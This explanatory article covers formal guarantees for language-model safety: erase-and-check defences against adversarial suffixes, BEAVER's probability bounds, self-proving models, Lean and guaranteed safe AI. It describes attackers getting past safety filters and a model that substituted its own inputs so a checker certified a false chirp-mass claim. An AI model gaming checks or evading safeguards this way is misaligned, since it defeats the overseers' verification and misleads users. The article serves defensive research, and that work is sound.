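Measuring distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent meaning, does not reliably solve this. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, tested whether edits that changed a text's meaning moved its embedding further than edits that preserved the meaning. They did for 98–100% of long paragraphs but only 20–30% of short queries. Many of the questions people type are short, though the queries tested were chosen to be difficult.

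A guarantee can avoid the problem by covering a purely mechanical change to the input. Attackers sometimes get a harmful request past a safety filter by adding a string of odd tokens to the end. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) describes a defence that also runs the filter on shortened versions of the prompt, with the last token removed, then the last two, and so on up to a set limit, such as 20. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. If the attacker added at most 20 tokens, one of the versions is the original request, so a filter that catches the original also catches the attack, whatever the added tokens are. But if the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, running it on 21 versions could flag up to 21% of harmless prompts. The proof also does not cover an attacker who rewords the request.

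### BEAVER

The verifiers above were designed for networks that always give the same output for the same input. Because language models choose tokens partly at random, one prompt can lead to both safe and unsafe responses. BEAVER, which Wadhwa and colleagues released in December 2025 and revised in 2026, bounds the probability that the response to a given prompt satisfies a rule. It works as follows:

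1. Start with an empty response, which has probability 1.
2. Pick the most probable response that is still unresolved.
3. If it is unfinished, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and replace it with all the longer responses these produce.
4. If it is finished, check it against the rule and add its probability to the total for "satisfies" or "violates".
5. Repeat from step 2 until every unresolved response is less probable than a chosen tolerance, or the computing budget runs out.

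Suppose that at some point responses with a total probability of 0.62 are known to satisfy the rule, responses with a total of 0.05 are known to violate it, and the remaining 0.33 is unresolved. The probability of a satisfactory response is then at least 0.62, if all the unresolved responses violate the rule, and at most 0.95, if they all satisfy it.

Now suppose the most probable unresolved response is unfinished and has probability 0.20. Running the model shows a 60% chance that the response ends there, so the finished version has probability $0.20\times0.6=0.12$. The bounds become 0.74 and 0.95 if it satisfies the rule, or 0.62 and 0.83 if it violates the rule. The bounds are valid at every step and have no confidence level, because the program adds up the model's probabilities instead of estimating them from samples.

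Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that expanding the most probable unfinished response first reaches any given tolerance with the fewest runs of the model. A longer response can never be more probable than its beginning. Every method must therefore expand all unfinished responses whose probability is above the tolerance, and this one expands only those.

### What BEAVER found

They tested five open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on three tasks. The rules forbade giving any of 3,294 email addresses taken from the company Enron, writing code that matched a pattern for insecure code, and producing text that a classifier scored as toxic. Each task had 300 prompts, which combined ordinary test requests with instructions designed to make the model misbehave. They called a prompt risky if the response had more than a 10% chance of breaking the task's rule, and safe otherwise. The table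 shows how many prompts BEAVER could classify on two of the tasks.

| Model | Code: risky | Code: safe | Code: undecided | Toxicity: risky | Toxicity: safe | Toxicity: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 | 54 | 143 | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 | 59 | 124 | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 | 19 | 161 | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 | 57 | 146 | 93 | 74 | 133 |
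| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 | 25 | 120 | 279 | 1 | 20 |

BEAVER proved more prompts risky than a sampling method did, 1.2 times as many on the code task and 7.6 times as many on the toxicity task, with fewer model runs. On the email task, where responses were very short, the two methods gave similar results, but sampling needed 13 times as many runs.

However, the sampling method had to meet an unusually strict standard. It added up the exact probabilities of the different responses it drew, so that it, like BEAVER, needed no confidence level. Someone content with 95% confidence can just count violations. The budget of 2,500 runs per prompt allows about 78 responses of 32 tokens. If 55 of these satisfied the rule, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the probability of satisfying it would be about 79%, which is low enough to call the prompt risky. BEAVER's advantage over ordinary sampling is therefore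 probably much smaller than 7.6 times, although its verdicts do not depend on which responses are drawn.

It is also hard to rule out rare failures with BEAVER. On the toxicity task, its average bounds for Qwen3-4B were 0.68 and 0.91, which leaves more than a fifth of the probability unresolved. Proving that fewer than one response in 1,000 is toxic would require the unresolved part to be below 0.1%. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) work on the opposite problem of proving that a rare failure is possible. They search for harmful responses and add up the probabilities of those they find. This can show that a model is unsafe even when ordinary sampling finds no harmful responses, but can never show that it is safe.

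To generalise beyond individual prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues treated the 300 prompts for each task as a random sample from all the combinations of request and hostile instruction. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the email prompts and at least 27% of the code prompts are risky for every model. For toxicity, the lower bound ranges from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 83% for each of the three worst models. The confidence level covers only the sampling of prompts, because the verdict on each prompt is exact. The prompts were deliberate attempts to cause failures, so these figures do not estimate what ordinary users see.

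The rule for counting leaks also limits what the bounds prove. Each email prompt gave five people's names and addresses at the same company, then asked for a sixth person's address. A model could work out the sixth address from the pattern without having memorised it. The rule would still count that as a leak, so the bounds prove that the address appears but not how the model got it.

A developer can use any rule that a program can check, as long as the rule always gives the same verdict on the same response. But verification requires the model's token probabilities, so outsiders usually cannot verify a commercial model. The guarantee applies at a temperature of 1 and to responses of limited length, at most 32 tokens (about a sentence) in these tests. The number of possible responses grows very quickly with length.

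### An answer that comes with its own proof

A user with one important question may not need to know how the model behaves in general. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models to give an answer and then prove to a checking program that it is correct. The paper later appeared as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.

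The checker $V$ must satisfy two conditions. Completeness means that for every input there is some proof of the correct answer that it accepts. Soundness means that for every input $x$, every wrong answer $y$ and every possible prover $P$,

$$\Pr\big[V \text{ accepts } y \text{ for } x \text{ after questioning } P\big]\le s,$$

where $s$ is a small number called the soundness error. The prover can be any model, including one that is trying to deceive the checker and has unlimited computing power.

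A standard way to make $s$ small is to have the checker choose its tests at random. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to check a claimed product of two tables of numbers, $AB=C$, without multiplying them. The checker picks a random column $r$ of zeros and ones and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. If the product is wrong, the two differ at least half the time. A wrong product therefore passes 20 independent checks with probability at most $1/2^{20}$, about one in a million. This probability comes from the checker's random choices, so it holds for any tables and any wrong answer.

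Some checks need no randomness. Suppose a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, and offers the equation $212-159=53$ as proof. The checker confirms that 53 divides both numbers ($212=4\times53$ and $159=3\times53$) and that the subtraction is right. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. In general, the checker accepts $y$ as the greatest common divisor of $x_1$ and $x_2$ if $y$ divides both and the model supplies whole numbers $a$ and $b$ such that

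$$a x_1+b x_2=y.$$

The soundness error here is zero, meaning that a wrong answer can never pass. For example, 1 divides both 212 and 159, but every sum of their multiples is a multiple of 53, so no choice of $a$ and $b$ gives 1.

Amit and colleagues trained small transformers (6.3 million parameters) to do this for numbers up to 10,000. The table shows how often each model answered correctly on 1,000 new pairs, and how often it also proved its answer.

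| Training | Correct | Correct and proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for passing the check | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The user can trust an accepted answer completely, but a failed proof is only weak evidence that the answer is wrong. In the second row, the checker rejected 39.7% of the answers, but only 1.2% of all the answers were wrong, so about 97% of the rejected ones were correct. Showing the model the intermediate steps of the calculation during training prevented most of these rejections of correct answers. The models also proved some answers that required more steps than the training examples contained, so they had learned more than how to copy those steps.

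The 96.0% is an average over one distribution of number pairs. On a different distribution the model might prove far fewer answers, which would make it less useful, but the checker would still accept no wrong ones.

The experiment shows that the training works, although a short program finds greatest common divisors faster than a neural network does. The method is more useful for problems where an answer is hard to find but easy to check, such as a timetable that satisfies hundreds of constraints. The answers are guaranteed only if the checker also runs when the model is used. Many developers now train language models with rewards for answers that pass an automatic check, but this does not guarantee that the models' later, unchecked answers are correct.

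Each task also needs its own checker and, with the methods developed so far, its own trained model. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that self-proving models rely on handwritten checkers, and studies trained ones instead. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a human reviewer who can make mistakes. People and trained networks can judge many more kinds of answer than a handwritten program can. But it is hard to establish a soundness error for them, because that requires showing that they reject wrong answers to every question, including answers designed to fool them.

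### Proving the wrong statement

Even a checker that never makes a mistake can approve the answer to a different question. In the divisor example, the checker has to take 212 and 159 from the user. If the model could supply these numbers, it could replace them with a pair for which its answer was correct.

In *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models*, Vyas and Stoev (2026) had language models propose designs in five fields, from drone rotors to drug particles, and used ordinary code to check the designs against physical equations. One request gave two orbiting bodies with masses of 36 and 29 suns and asked the system to confirm that their chirp mass, a quantity used in gravitational-wave astronomy, was 50 suns. The true value is 28.1. When the model could submit the masses to the checker, it sometimes substituted a different pair for which 50 was correct,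 and the checker approved the result for that pair. The system issued false certificates of this kind in 19 of 45 trials on similar requests, although 15 of those trials used a checker with a deliberate bug.

Vyas and Stoev then fixed the masses as read-only inputs and had the checker calculate the chirp mass itself. As expected, the checker issued no false certificates across 80 trials in all five fields, including some with the bug, because the model could no longer change the question. The checker's feedback also helped Gemini 2.5 Flash with possible requests. The model produced valid designs for 44 of 50 with the feedback and 26 of 50 without it.

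Mathematicians face the same issue with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A small program at its core checks every step, so readers do not have to trust the person or model that wrote the proof. They still have to check that the formal statement means what it should. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody has proved it. If someone wrote it in Lean but left out the requirement that the second number be prime, Lean would accept a trivial proof, since every such number is 2 plus some other number.

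Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking a long proof, which makes Lean useful when models write mathematics faster than people can read it. A reader can accept a result with a Lean proof after checking its statement and definitions, even if the model is often wrong elsewhere. If a result has no formal proof, mathematicians still have to check the argument for errors.

### Guaranteed safe AI

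In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want to extend proofs like these to AI systems that act in the world. They argue that testing cannot justify enough confidence in a dangerous system, because testers can miss serious failures and attackers may be better at finding them. For example, OpenAI's testers spent months on ChatGPT, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release.

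The proposal has three parts: a safety specification, a world model and a verifier. Suppose an AI system controls an insulin pump. The safety specification might require the patient's blood sugar to stay above a dangerous level for the next 24 hours with a probability of at least 99.99%. The world model describes how blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise. The verifier proves that the system's doses meet the specification in the world that the model describes. The proof needs a world model because the specification is about what happens to the patient, whereas a rule about outputs alone, such as a maximum dose, could be verified without one.

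The proposal is most convincing where engineers already write such specifications, for example to stop robots from colliding. It is much harder to apply to a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person and the situation, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using substitutes for harm that are easier to define, or combining several specifications. But a system can satisfy a substitute and still cause harm that the substitute leaves out.

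Koomullil's experiment with an agent suggests how large that gap can be. The agent worked with files in a closed test environment, and a system built on Lean let it act only if the action met formal conditions. Koomullil inserted unsafe actions, and the system blocked 67% of them, compared with 28% for a simple list of forbidden commands. It blocked no harmless actions. The other third of the unsafe actions met every condition he had written down, which left the system well short of its 95% target. A developer could use the log to find and add the conditions that were missing in these cases, but would still not know how many others were missing.

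Another objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues make three replies:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount.
- An AI system can pose a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and if that is possible, sufficiently accurate world models should be possible too.
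- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least states them openly.

The last reply is right and gives a good reason to prefer explicit assumptions, but stating an assumption does not make it true. The reply about dangerous systems is weaker. A system can do harm if it predicts the results of one plan that works, but a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do. The system's ability to predict may also be in a network that nobody can inspect, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues want world models that people can audit. They accept that accuracy and ease of understanding may conflict when the model has to include human behaviour.

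They suggest accounting for human behaviour by listing a range of things people might do and proving the system safe for all of them. For the pump, the proof could cover every meal from nothing to a very large one, so nobody would have to predict what the patient will eat. But a wider range limits what the system can safely do. A pump that must be safe even if the patient eats nothing may give too little insulin after a large meal.

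Including uncertainty in the model leads to a question that the proof cannot answer. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example in which the world model is wrong with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ at each step. If a proof shows that the system is safe for $n$ steps in the model, it is safe in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

With an error probability $\epsilon$ of one in a million, this is 99.9% over 1,000 steps, but with one in a thousand it is only 37%, even though the proof is just as valid. Somebody has to justify the value of $\epsilon$. If they do it by testing, then by the rule of three they need about 3 million independent steps without an error in the world model to show that $\epsilon$ is below one in a million. They would also have to assume that later steps come from the same distribution.
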